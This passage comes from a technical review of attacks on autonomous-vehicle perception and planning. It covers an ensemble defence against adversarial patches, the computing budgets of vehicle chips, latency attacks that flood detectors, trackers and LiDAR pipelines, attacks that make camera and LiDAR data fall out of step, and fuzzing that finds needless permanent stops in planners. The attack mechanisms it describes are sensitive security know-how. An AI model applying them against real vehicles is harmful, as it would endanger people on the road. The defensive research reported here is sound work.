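In the test that produced the 19.5%, the ensemble accepted any object that any variant reported, so false detections accumulated and precision on clean images fell to 42.4.

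### Always on or on demand

AdROD has two modes. The always-on mode, AdROD-I, runs ten variants on every frame and uses their disagreement to tell patched signs from spurious objects. A patch rarely fools all ten, so their scores for a patched sign vary widely, while their scores for a spurious object tend to be similar. The software keeps every detection with a confidence of at least 0.5. It keeps a weaker one only if it ranks among the frame's ten candidates with the most disagreement. It then adds the results of the original detector, which works on the unshuffled image. These steps recover most of the lost precision, bringing it back to 54.1 on clean images.

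The on-demand mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. Real objects usually leave the picture gradually as they shrink with distance, pass behind something or move out of frame, but a patched sign tends to vanish from one frame to the next once the car is close enough for the patch to work. The tracker predicts where the missing sign should be, and if the sign stays missing for three frames, the software starts the ensemble. It runs the variants one at a time and stops once they recover every missing object. If the variants keep failing, the software issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

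The on-demand mode can detect an object's disappearance only if the tracker has already recorded that object. If a sign stands just beyond a bend and the patch hides it from the first frame, the tracker has no record of the sign and never starts the ensemble. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the ensemble at regular intervals as a fallback.

### Tests with printed patches

The team attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The undefended detector found the sign reliably until the camera was 12 metres away. The patch then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. Over the whole approach, it succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames against the always-on mode and 5.8% against the on-demand mode.

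Three of the four commercial cars in the previous section keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. Even with no further defence, they might have stored this sign before the patch took effect. AdROD matters more for a car without such a memory, or against a patch that works from farther away.

The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. A car drove at 20 km/h with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign look smaller. The organisers gave the team the recordings afterwards. The team had prepared two versions of the patch for different image resolutions.

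| Patch | No defence | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High resolution | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Low resolution | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |

These rates are consistent with about 30 frames per patch, so the differences between the two modes may be due to chance, but the drop from the undefended detector is too large for that. A patch that hides a sign in a third of frames is a much greater threat than one that hides it in 2.5%. A car can tolerate such a rate if the misses are scattered over the approach, but not if they cluster just before it has to brake.

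### How well camera defences transfer

Wu and colleagues also compared AdROD with six other defences on edited images that each contained one patched object. The table gives attack success rates for eight of their ten attacks and two of the other defences. Adversarial training adds patched images to a detector's training data, in this case only images of patched stop signs. SAC uses a second network to find patches and blank them out.

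| Target and patch | No defence | Trained on stop-sign patches | SAC | AdROD, always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% | 70.1% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5% | 9.3% | 37.5% | 15.3% |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5% | 67.6% | 63.5% | 17.2% |
| Person, square | 58.7% | 64.6% | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light, flush | 44.3% | 23.4% | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9% | 48.3% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
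| Car, fixed position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 64.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, free position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 53.4% | 28.8% |

Training on stop-sign patches gave the best protection for stop signs but almost none for people. Against the square patch on a person, the trained detector did worse than the undefended one. Some of the protection carried over to traffic lights and cars. SAC gave excellent protection for traffic lights but had no effect on stop signs, probably because it searches for square patches with a busy texture.

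AdROD had the lowest or second-lowest rate against all ten attacks. A manufacturer cannot predict which object an attacker will choose, so this consistency is more useful than a better result on stop signs alone. The result also held for another kind of attack, a semi-transparent pattern over the whole sign, at opacities up to 30%. Above that, every defence did badly. The method also worked on Faster R-CNN, a differently built detector. The outdoor patch succeeded against that detector in 63.5% of frames without a defence and in about 9% with the always-on mode, which needed only two variants.

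AdROD deals only with removal attacks, which leaves invented objects as a serious gap. The commercial cars in the previous section mostly resisted removal patches but nearly always accepted false signs. The always-on mode could even make false signs more effective, because it keeps weak detections on which the variants disagree. A poster that fools only a few variants might produce such a detection, but the team did not test this.

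### Attackers who know the design

An attacker does not need to know which variants a car will use if one patch can fool most of them. Wu and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks based on this idea, again with SysAdv patches on edited images of stop signs. The attacker has the HyperNetwork, uses it to generate sample variants, and searches for a patch that, on average, hides the sign from the original detector and the samples.

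Attack success against the always-on mode rose from 19.5% to 25.7% with two sample variants, but fell to 15.3% with ten. The other attack was also designed to make the variants agree about the sign, so that the software would not flag it as suspicious. Its success rate never exceeded 25.7%, since it seems hard to make a patch that both hides the sign well and affects every variant equally.

These tests are sensible but probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The patch computed with ten samples hid the sign from the undefended detector in only 22% of frames, compared with 73% for the ordinary patch. The search had largely failed to find any good patch, so a more thorough search might succeed more often.

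Both attacks also targeted the always-on mode. An attacker who knows about the on-demand mode would try to hide the sign before the tracker first detects it, or make it fade slowly enough to look like an ordinary disappearance.

### What ten detectors cost

Wu and colleagues measured speed on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer. The original detector processes 66.9 frames a second, compared with 5.4 for the always-on mode with ten variants.

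If one run of the original detector counts as 1, the always-on mode with K variants costs

1.148K + 1.63

or about 13.1 for ten. Of the 1.148 for each variant, generating the weights takes 0.169 and shuffling the image 0.041. Almost all the rest is the work of running the detector. Low-rank updates therefore make the ensemble practical to train and store, but they do little to make it faster. The thousands of observers in a guaranteed position estimate can be cheaper than these ten variants, because each observer needs so little arithmetic.

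The on-demand mode's computing load is only 1.03 when nothing is wrong. In the outdoor attack, the load averaged 5.08, equivalent to between three and four variants per frame, and the mode processed 13.9 frames a second. When the variants cannot recover a missing object, all ten run and the load is again about 13.1. A designer who has to guarantee a response time must plan for this worst case, especially since an attacker might trigger the ensemble on purpose to slow the car's perception.

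Among the other defences, SAC has a running time of 5.6 on the same scale. ObjectSeeker, which runs a detector on many partly masked copies of the image, reaches 96.6, or about 1.4 seconds per frame on this computer. Adversarial training adds no running time once the car is on the road, which helps to explain its appeal despite the poor transfer.

*Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the maximum delay between receiving sensor data and issuing a command. To adjust its controls every metre, a car must complete this step in less than 90 milliseconds at 40 km/h, or 36 milliseconds at 100 km/h. The always-on mode takes about 185 milliseconds per frame for detection alone.

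### Working the example at 40 km/h

A car at 40 km/h covers 11.1 metres a second, so it moves 0.17 metres between frames with the single detector and 2.1 metres with the always-on ensemble.

Suppose the car brakes only after detecting a stop sign three times, to avoid reacting to a momentary error. If the software processes one frame after another, the car travels about 0.5 metres between the first image and the third result with a single detector, and about 6.2 metres with the ensemble of ten. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 12.3 metres. To stop at the sign, the car must therefore first detect it from about 12.8 metres away with one detector, or about 18.5 metres away with the ensemble.

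If a patch hides the sign from the single detector once the car is within 12 metres, the detector's speed no longer helps. The ensemble is slower but can still find the sign. Which one stops the car depends on the distance at which the patch takes effect, the car's speed and the number of frames left.

The team tested this in closed loop with OpenCDA, an open-source driving system connected to the CARLA simulator. The simulated car started to brake after detecting the stop sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, it stopped before the line at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with or without AdROD. The table shows the results with a SysAdv patch on the sign. A marginal stop is one on the line or slightly beyond it.

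| Speed | Perception updates per second | No defence | Always on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–35 km/h | 20 | Rapidly worse as speed rises | No missed stops | No missed stops |
| 40 km/h | 20 | Worst result | No missed stops | A rare missed stop |
| 20–30 km/h | 5–20 | Depends mainly on speed | Missed and marginal stops near zero | Missed and marginal stops near zero |
| 40 km/h | 5–10 | Depends mainly on speed | No missed stops | More missed and marginal stops |

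When the team weakened the patch slightly by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings, the undefended car still missed more than half its stops at 40 km/h.

The on-demand mode stopped the car slightly earlier than the always-on mode at speeds up to 35 km/h, but later at 40 km/h, because it waits three frames to confirm that a sign has vanished. At five updates a second, three frames last 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 6.7 metres. When computing time is short, updates slow down and this wait gets longer, so the on-demand mode is affected more than the always-on mode.

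The always-on mode missed no stops at five updates a second, which is encouraging because the Xavier achieves a similar rate of 5.4. But the simulation reduced only how often perception ran, and the team describe no added processing delay. A computer that needs 185 milliseconds per frame also delivers each result 185 milliseconds late, during which a car at 40 km/h travels another 2.1 metres.

The tests included no speed above 40 km/h. Braking at the same rate from 80 km/h takes 49 metres instead of 12.3, so the car would have to recognise a sign from much farther away, when it looks much smaller. The tests also did not include a car with several cameras, all of which would need processing on the same computer.

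### The budget of a whole vehicle

The Xavier chip dates from 2018, and current vehicle computers are far more powerful. NVIDIA's *DRIVE Hyperion* describes a reference design that carmakers can build on. The latest version of the design has two Thor chips, each with up to 1,000 TOPS (trillion simple operations per second), and takes data from 14 outside cameras, 9 radars, a LiDAR and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Poorsartep's *NVIDIA Expands Global DRIVE Hyperion Ecosystem* gives roughly 1,000 TOPS for the pair, but NVIDIA's specification for a development kit with a single Thor chip supports the figure of 1,000 TOPS per chip.

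NVIDIA (2025) lists 60 TOPS for a board with two Xavier chips, so one Thor has about 33 times the arithmetic capacity of one Xavier. If detectors speeded up by the same factor, which is optimistic, a Thor could run YOLO-small about 2,230 times a second. That gives a rough idea of what AdROD would take from the budget at 20 frames a second per camera:

| What runs | Detector runs per second | Share of one Thor chip |
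|---|---|---|
| One detector on 14 cameras | 280 | 13% |
| On-demand mode on 14 cameras, no attack | 288 | 13% |
| Always-on mode on 2 front cameras | 524 | 24% |
| Always-on mode on 14 cameras | 3,670 | 165% |

The computer appears to have enough capacity to protect the front cameras, but protecting every camera all the time would take more than one of its two chips. That would leave less than one chip for processing LiDAR and radar data, predicting other road users' movements and planning a path. A larger detector than YOLO-small would need more compute in every case.

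Some of the capacity has to stay free in case a chip fails. NVIDIA's *In-Vehicle Computing* presents the two Thor chips as providing the performance and redundancy for level 4, at which a car drives without a human to fall back on, but it gives no figure for the reserve. NVIDIA's *Living in the Future* describes Adam, an earlier computer from the Chinese carmaker NIO with four Orin chips, the generation before Thor. Two process the eight gigabytes of data that the sensors produce every second, and a third is a backup. If a carmaker kept one of Hyperion's two chips as a backup, the always-on ensemble for 14 cameras would not fit on the other, even if that chip ran nothing else.

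A carmaker could run the ensemble on the backup chip during normal operation and stop running it when a fault occurs. The car would then lose its protection against patches while handling the fault. This may be acceptable if the car only has to pull over, but an attacker who could cause the fault would benefit from the lost protection.

Power is also limited. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that NVIDIA's Pegasus computer drew 500 watts for 320 TOPS, and that sensors and communications brought the total above 1,000 watts. They cited a reduction of up to 30% in an electric car's range. According to NVIDIA, the development kit for Thor draws up to 350 watts for 1,000 TOPS. That is about 4.5 times as many operations per watt as Pegasus. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* gives 40 to 130 watts for a robotics module with the Thor chip, so much of the kit's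 350 watts probably goes to other components or is a safety margin.

An electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres at an average of 40 km/h draws an average of 6,000 watts. An extra 350 watts would shorten its range by between 5% and 6%, and an extra 700 watts by about 10%. An ensemble that kept a second chip busy would reduce range on every trip, even if no one attacked the car.

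### Whether faster chips will remove the limit

If the detector stays the same size, faster hardware will probably solve this problem. A Thor from 2024 has 33 times the capacity of a Xavier from 2018, and ten copies of a small detector will soon use only a small share of the computer's capacity.

Driving models have not stayed the same size. According to 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), Tesla's head of AI said that the network in version 15 of the company's driving software had grown from about 1 billion parameters to about 10 billion. It runs on AI4, a computer that was already in Tesla's cars. If c is the cost of running the main model once and C is the capacity of the computer, an ensemble of K copies takes up a share

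Kc/C

of the computer. Faster chips raise C, but if developers respond with larger models, c rises too and the share stays the same. A model that uses more than a tenth of the computer leaves no room for ten copies, in any generation of chips.

Memory bandwidth may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. By NVIDIA's figures, the Thor chip has 3.9 times the arithmetic capacity of Orin but only 1.3 times the memory bandwidth, 273 gigabytes a second compared with 205. At 273 gigabytes a second, Thor needs about 37 milliseconds to read the weights of a model with 10 billion one-byte parameters once, and would need 370 milliseconds to read ten separate versions. Low-rank updates could help because the variants share the original weights, which software could in principle read once for all ten, but the arithmetic would still be ten times as much.

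The supply of faster chips can be uncertain, as Tesla's recent experience shows. According to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, Elon Musk decided to abandon AI4.5, the planned successor to AI4. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) relays that the chip could not move data fast enough. It would have had about twice AI4's memory but only about 10% more computing power and bandwidth. Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation.

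However, the computers sometimes have spare capacity. Musk wrote that a new display in version 15, which generates live video of the car's surroundings for the people inside, uses half the capacity of one of AI4's neural-network accelerators. Tesla could have used that capacity for a defence. At least in this case, the computing time devoted to security depends on the manufacturer's priorities as well as the hardware.

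The most promising use of faster chips is probably to run an ensemble only of small detectors for critical objects, such as stop signs and pedestrians. The ensemble would use less of the chip's capacity with each generation, while the main model grew. The car would then need a rule for when the small detectors detect a sign and the main model does not, the same kind of conflict that arises between a camera and a LiDAR.

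Faster chips also don't help cars already on the road. 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD v15升级只认HW4，机构警告国内Orin-X车型2028年或步后尘* (2026) reports that version 15 of Tesla's FSD does not run on the older HW3 computer, so owners of HW3 cars get a reduced edition of version 14. According to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), Musk has conceded that a design fault slows this computer in about four million cars. The market research firm Counterpoint expects Chinese cars with Orin chips from 2022 to 2024 to reach a similar limit in 2028 or 2029, when many will still have years of use left.

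## Attacks that make perception late

An ensemble slows perception by an amount its designer can measure in advance. An attacker can also slow perception with a latency attack, which gives the car's sensors input that takes unusually long to process. The detections may still be correct but can arrive too late for the car to act on them.

### How extra boxes use up time

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same pedestrian, and a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If none of them overlap, it has to compare every pair, so n boxes need

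n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. That is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. If 10,000 boxes all overlap, the first round deletes all but one, after only 9,999 comparisons. A latency attack therefore tries to fill the scene with small, scattered boxes that score just high enough to count.

Processing time rises much less steeply than the number of comparisons, because a graphics card does many of them at once. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a September 2026 survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues, describes an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000. The total time per image rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

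The survey also covers EVADE, in which Monteuuis and colleagues independently re-tested four NMS attacks. They estimated that when NMS runs on a graphics card, no attack could create enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, an attack on the YOLOv5 detector could make NMS take up to two seconds, because YOLOv5 passes it up to 25,000 boxes. With YOLOv8, which passes at most 8,000, NMS would stay under half a second.

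Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the DETR family (which includes RT-DETR), don't use NMS. They learn to output one box per object and make a fixed number of predictions for every image. According to Gu and colleagues, an attack called TrackFlood changed these detectors' running time by no more than 1%, but its false detections slowed the tracker that runs after them. With faint changes to the image and one common tracker, total time rose by 9% to 47%, and no frame missed a 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as strong and a different tracker, total time was 13.5 times as long, and every frame missed the deadline.

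### SlowTrack: filling the tracker

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, were the first to attack the running time of detection and tracking together. Trackers carry objects through missed detections, so false objects also stay for a while. If the tracker keeps lost objects for R frames and the detector reports at most D objects per frame, an attacker can build up as many as

R × D

false tracks. With R = 30 and D = 300, that is 9,000 tracks, and the tracker has to compare each of them with up to 300 new detections in every frame. A limit on detections per frame therefore does not stop the attack.

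The team altered the images in MOT17, a public set of videos for testing trackers, and measured delays on three desktop graphics cards. The table gives the results on an RTX 2080 Ti. The normal times are estimates calculated from the team's reported slowdowns.

| Tracker | Normal time | Time under attack | Simulated runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 21 ms | 1,082 ms | 19 of 20 |
| FairMOT | 44 ms | 1,731 ms | 20 of 20 |
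| ByteTrack | 60 ms | 621 ms | 17 of 20 |
| BoT-SORT | 160 ms | 4,101 ms | 20 of 20 |

A delay of 1,082 milliseconds adds 12 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h, which roughly doubles it in the braking example from the previous section.

The crash rate averages 95%, although the paper's introduction gives 70%. The crashes occurred in a simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, in one scenario where another car changes lanes and one at a junction with a stop sign. The team inserted delays based on their separate measurements instead of showing the simulated car attacked images, so the simulations test what such a delay would do, but not whether an attacker could cause it on a road. Both scenarios involve a second car on a conflicting path. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that late detection leads to a collision only in carefully designed scenarios, since the outcome depends on how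 fast the two vehicles approach each other.

The attack also requires white-box knowledge of the detector. Ma and colleagues made a patch version that caused a larger slowdown, but they tested it only digitally. *SlowPerception* (2024) projected patterns into real driving scenes, filmed from the viewpoint of a moving car. Perception software took 2.5 seconds on average to process the recordings and was tracking 1,918 objects, nearly all of them presumably false.

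The length of the delay depends heavily on the system. A later test cited by Gu and colleagues ran SlowTrack against ByteTrack and a different detector on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. The tracker's own processing time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, a serious increase but still far below a second.

A huge slowdown in one step can also have a modest effect on the total. If a step normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the total becomes

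1 + f(A − 1)

times as long. If tracking takes 5% of a 40-millisecond process and slows down a hundredfold, the total is about six times as long, or 238 milliseconds. A headline figure for one step says little about the danger unless the reader also knows the step's share and the deadline.

### SlowLiDAR: slow code and fast code

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SlowLiDAR*, did the same for LiDAR. They edited scans from the KITTI data set, either moving existing points slightly or adding up to 3% more points, so that a detector would propose many scattered boxes. They tested six detectors on one CPU (Ryzen 9 3900X) and two GPUs (RTX 3070 Ti and RTX 3090 Ti), and reported ratios instead of times in milliseconds.

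On the 3090 Ti, moving points made three of the detectors take 86 to 328 times as long as normal, and the other three 3.9 to 5.2 times as long. The difference arose mainly because the three worst-affected detectors ran the NMS step in Python, which is slow for this purpose, while the others ran it in C++ or on a graphics card. PointPillars, which driving software uses, took 4.1 times as long. A manufacturer's optimised code would probably behave more like the less affected detectors, so the larger figures are a poor guide to commercial cars.

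The attack transfers poorly between detectors. Scans designed for PointPillars increased the number of boxes PointPillars proposed by a factor of more than 160, but scans designed for VoxelNet, another detector, increased that number only about fourfold. All the tests were digital, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether real laser signals could place points accurately enough for the attack to work.

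### When one sensor's data is old

Delay can also do harm without any extra computation. Fusion software has to pair each camera image with a LiDAR scan from the same moment. It usually accepts a pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where t_C and t_L are the times stamped on the image and the scan, and τ is the permitted gap. The software has no other record of when the sensors captured the data. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, exploited this with an attack called DejaVu, which makes the software pair a current image with an old scan.

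DejaVu needs access to the car's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port or a hacked component, so it is not an attack from the roadside. But the results show how sensitive fusion is to delays from other causes too. The table gives mean average precision when one sensor's data was a single frame late.

| Model and object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late | Camera one frame late |
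|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | Almost unchanged |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | Almost unchanged |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | About 82 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | Slightly lower |

The 88.5% relative drop the team highlights is from 84.1 to 9.7. MVXNet's data came from KITTI, where each frame lasts about a tenth of a second.

Much of the loss in precision probably comes from misplaced boxes rather than missing ones, so the score does not mean that the car failed to detect nearly nine in ten vehicles. A box counts as correct only if it closely overlaps the object's true position, and a late scan puts boxes where the objects used to be. When the team delayed both of BEVFusion's sensors by one frame, their data still matched, yet precision for cars fell to 9.6. A box 1.4 metres out of place can still affect the car's planning.

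Longer delays can make a perception system miss objects. Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recorded nuScenes scene, and BEVFusion missed a vehicle just 10 metres ahead. If a car were driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary vehicle 10 metres away, LiDAR data from one second earlier would place that vehicle 21 metres away, while the current camera image would show it at 10 metres. This was a proof of concept, and the team give no failure rate.

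They suggest that an attacker could create such a gap by slowing down the processing of one sensor. Whether that works depends on the fusion software. If it combines the latest result from each sensor, the two results will not match. If it waits for results with matching times, they will be consistent but both will arrive late.

Shahriar and colleagues also ran their attack on Autoware in a simulator by resending old LiDAR scans with new time stamps. In one run, the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They have not tested the attack on a real car.

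Cryptography can help against these attacks because they tamper with digital messages or clocks, whereas it can't help against a false laser echo. The team recommend signed time stamps from secure hardware. They also built a detector that checks whether camera and LiDAR features match over three consecutive pairs. It scored 0.97 and 0.99 on two data sets when the delay was constant, but 0.92 and 0.88 when the delay varied at random (guessing scores 0.5).

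### What the defences save and what they cost

The most direct defence against extra work is to limit it, but the limit has to come before the slow step. EVADE lowered the maximum number of boxes leaving NMS from 300 to 10, which cut the number under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. This saved NMS no time, because it had already made all its comparisons before the limit applied. The limit only reduced the number of new detections passed to the tracker in each frame.

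TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, limits the tracks and detections that enter each of the tracker's matching steps. It also monitors the tracker for unusual counts and responds to them by restricting new tracks and deleting suspicious ones. The table compares the defences using figures from Gu and colleagues. A tracking accuracy of 100 is perfect.

| Defence | Measured benefit | Accuracy cost without an attack |
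|---|---|---|
| Limit before matching (TrackShield) | Tracking time under attack falls from 140 to 12.6 ms | Not reported separately |
| The same limit with runtime monitoring | Tracking time falls to 6.3 ms; missed 50 ms deadlines fall from 100% to 0.7% | About 1 point with a cautious alarm; from 57.2 to 14.7 with the most sensitive |
| Limit between detector and tracker (TrackFlood) | Total time at most 3% above normal under a faint attack | 33% to 58% of genuine detections discarded |
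| Constant-time NMS | Running time no longer depends on the image | Not reported |
| Robust training | 43 frames a second under attack instead of 13 | Not reported |

TrackShield has the best evidence. On an embedded computer, it reduced the delay caused by a published attack and took only about a millisecond per frame. But it does not restore the accuracy lost to the attack, and it protects only the matching steps. When TrackShield was used in a tracker that also compares objects' appearance, that comparison took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds needed under attack.

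Constant-time NMS takes equally long for every image by always allowing for the largest permitted number of boxes. The drawback is that it takes as long on an empty road as it does during an attack. It was designed to stop attackers from learning about a model by timing it, and no one has measured how well it protects a car's deadlines.

None of the defences in the table has faced an adaptive latency attack. Such attacks have been tested only against twelve simple ways of cleaning up an image before detection, such as compression, blurring and random resizing, and they defeated all twelve. That test was on a system that sends difficult images from a small device to a cloud server, not on a car, but the result still casts doubt on similar defences for cars. One of these, a resizing method, cut NMS time by 90% in a test without an adaptive attacker.

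### When a limit discards a pedestrian

A limit on the number of boxes normally keeps those with the highest scores. Suppose it keeps 300, and an attack creates 400 false boxes that each score 0.6. A half-hidden pedestrian's box that scores 0.45 would pass Autoware's threshold of 0.35, but it ranks below 300th, so the software drops it. The limit keeps perception on time, but it also lets a latency attack remove real objects.

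This can also happen without an attacker. The limit of 10 in the EVADE test suited everyday photographs, but a crossing with a dozen people would exceed it. TrackShield sets each limit so that 99% of ordinary frames stay below it. The remaining 1% are the most crowded scenes, where a missed person is especially dangerous. TrackFlood's designers also limit each region of the image separately, so that false boxes in the sky cannot displace objects on the road. But people at a crossing stand close together, and a regional limit could discard some of them first.

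### Triggering a defence to waste time

If a defence starts only when something looks wrong, as AdROD's on-demand mode does, an attacker can decide how often it runs. If a normal frame takes time t₀, a frame with the defence running takes t₁, and the defence runs in a share p of frames, the average time is

(1 − p)t₀ + p·t₁

In ordinary driving p is close to zero, but under attack it can approach one, so the computer has to be fast enough for t₁ in every frame.

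The alternative is to ration the extra computation, as the cloud system described above did by limiting how many difficult images unverified users could send to the server. During an attack, this cut the longest waits for genuine users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system also refused 52% of legitimate requests from unverified users, up from 2.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

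A car with a similar limit would have to refuse its own software's requests to run the extra detectors once the limit was reached. If the detectors could run for only two seconds in every ten, an attacker could use up those two seconds with a harmless flickering sign and place the real patch a little farther down the road, where the car would reach it before the detectors could run again.

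## When false detections reach the planner: braking, stopping and fallback

A false or late detection does harm only if it changes how the car moves. That depends on the planner, which designers usually make cautious because a needless stop is far less serious than a crash. An attacker can exploit this caution. Some planners have stopped permanently because of a few objects beside the road, even though every sensor was working correctly.

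### How two boxes can block an empty lane

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied behavioural planning, the step that chooses between actions such as driving on, stopping and changing lanes. They looked for harmless objects that make a car abandon an action it could safely take.

One of their examples comes from version 5.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The planner keeps a fixed distance b from every stationary object. If objects stand just outside both edges of a lane of width L, the planner treats the lane as open only if

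L − 2b ≥ w

where w is the width of the car. Apollo's settings were 0.4 metres for b and 2.11 metres for w. A narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide, which leaves 1.9 metres, so the planner concludes that an empty lane is blocked. On a single-lane road the car then stops and never restarts. Autoware.AI, the earlier generation of Autoware, kept 1.2 metres from every object, which leaves only 0.3 metres of the same lane.

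In a simulation, a car running Autoware.AI stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes at the roadside. It was still there half an hour later, and the team confirmed from the code that it would never move. They also drove a real car by hand between a box and a rubbish bin, along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park. Autoware detected both objects correctly from the LiDAR data and decided to stop in every frame. Because the planner was not controlling the car, this test confirms only the decision to stop.

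### How PlanFuzz searched for such flaws

A test program can easily recognise a crash, but a needless stop is harder to recognise because stopping is often right. Wan and colleagues' tool, PlanFuzz, uses rules based on ordinary driving norms. Each rule specifies a driving situation, where objects may be, and what the car should do. For example, a car following a lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside that lane, so if the car stops, the tool has found a flaw.

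The search works like this:

1. PlanFuzz adds boxes, bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles to a scene from a simulated drive. It moves any object that breaks the rule to the nearest permitted position.
2. It gives the planner the exact positions of all objects, so perception errors cannot affect the result.
3. It measures how close the planner's code came to a decision to stop. In the lane example, the closer L − 2b falls to w, the better the arrangement scores.
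4. It keeps the best arrangements, varies and combines them, and repeats the process until the planner stops or the scores no longer improve.

The third step matters because the planner usually outputs only "go" or "stop", which doesn't show whether a search is getting closer to a flaw. Without this measure, PlanFuzz took 4.5 times as long on average. With it, PlanFuzz needed an average of 46 seconds per flaw, while a conventional testing tool with neither the measure nor the rules found no flaws in 24 hours.

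PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and two in Autoware.AI. Seven of the nine could stop a car permanently. At a junction with stop signs, Apollo treated bicycles parked off the road as traffic and waited for them to go first. Apollo also gave up a lane change because a car was following close behind, even though the other lane was empty.

Wan and colleagues attribute one flaw to a probable coding error and the other eight to excessive caution. These eight are harder to fix, because a smaller safety distance could cause collisions. The team suggest making the distance depend on speed, but leave the design to future work. With a rule such as

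b = 0.1 + 0.03v

where v is the speed in metres per second, the car would keep 0.4 metres away at 36 km/h. To pass the boxes in the 2.7-metre lane, b must be at most 0.295 metres, so the car could drive through at up to about 23 km/h. A human driver would probably do much the same.

### Tests of later planners

The Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest when Wan and colleagues published. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested version 7.0 with a tool that also checks whether the car gets stuck. The tool ran 20,635 simulated drives and found 520 cases in which the car crashed, stopped moving or failed to complete its route. The team traced these to 15 causes and fixed four of those causes without apparent side effects. The tests varied the behaviour of other vehicles but not roadside objects, so it is unclear whether the flaws PlanFuzz found remain in version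 7.0. They also exercised only 63% of the planner's decision branches.

Other studies confirm that excessive caution is common, and that an overcautious system can also drive unsafely. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2024 study of four open driving systems, found that Apollo either crossed some junctions with traffic lights unsafely or failed to cross them at all. *Decictor* (2024) changed simulated scenes in ways that left the best path open, and found cases in which Apollo no longer took it.

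Autoware's current software, Autoware Universe, has a different planner from the one Wan and colleagues tested. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that Autoware Universe yielded to a car facing a red light on a crossing road, because it predicted that the car would drive on. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation. In October 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reported 252 simulated approaches to a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane. Autoware never hit the vehicle, but in a third of the runs it drove past without stopping, once with 24 centimetres to spare, so it does not always keep the old distance of 1.2 metres. That makes the original two-box attack less likely to work, but only a new search could rule out similar flaws.

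### When a perception error becomes motion

PlanFuzz starts with correct data, whereas attacks on sensors have to get a false object as far as the planner. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that researchers rarely establish whether the vehicle then does anything dangerous. The roadside-laser crash test described earlier is one exception.

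Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who surveyed 121 papers, try to fill this gap by reasoning through each attack. For each one, they drew a graph whose points are errors and whose links are the conditions under which one error causes the next. Three properties largely determine whether an error reaches the brakes.

**Precision** is how accurately the attacker can produce the intended error. A false car that appears a few metres to the side of its intended position may be in the wrong lane, where the planner does not need to brake for it. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and the attacker's ignorance of the car's exact hardware all reduce precision.

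An attack's **persistence** matters because trackers and filters correct brief faults. A false obstacle has to last for several frames before the car brakes for it, and an attacker who hides a real obstacle must keep it hidden. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack as only moderately persistent if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. They cite an attack on motion prediction that was much harder to sustain for six frames than for one.

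Even a short gap in detection can be dangerous at the wrong moment. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated drive in which Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost her for a few frames and planned a new path as if she were not there. By the time it detected her again, it could not avoid hitting her.

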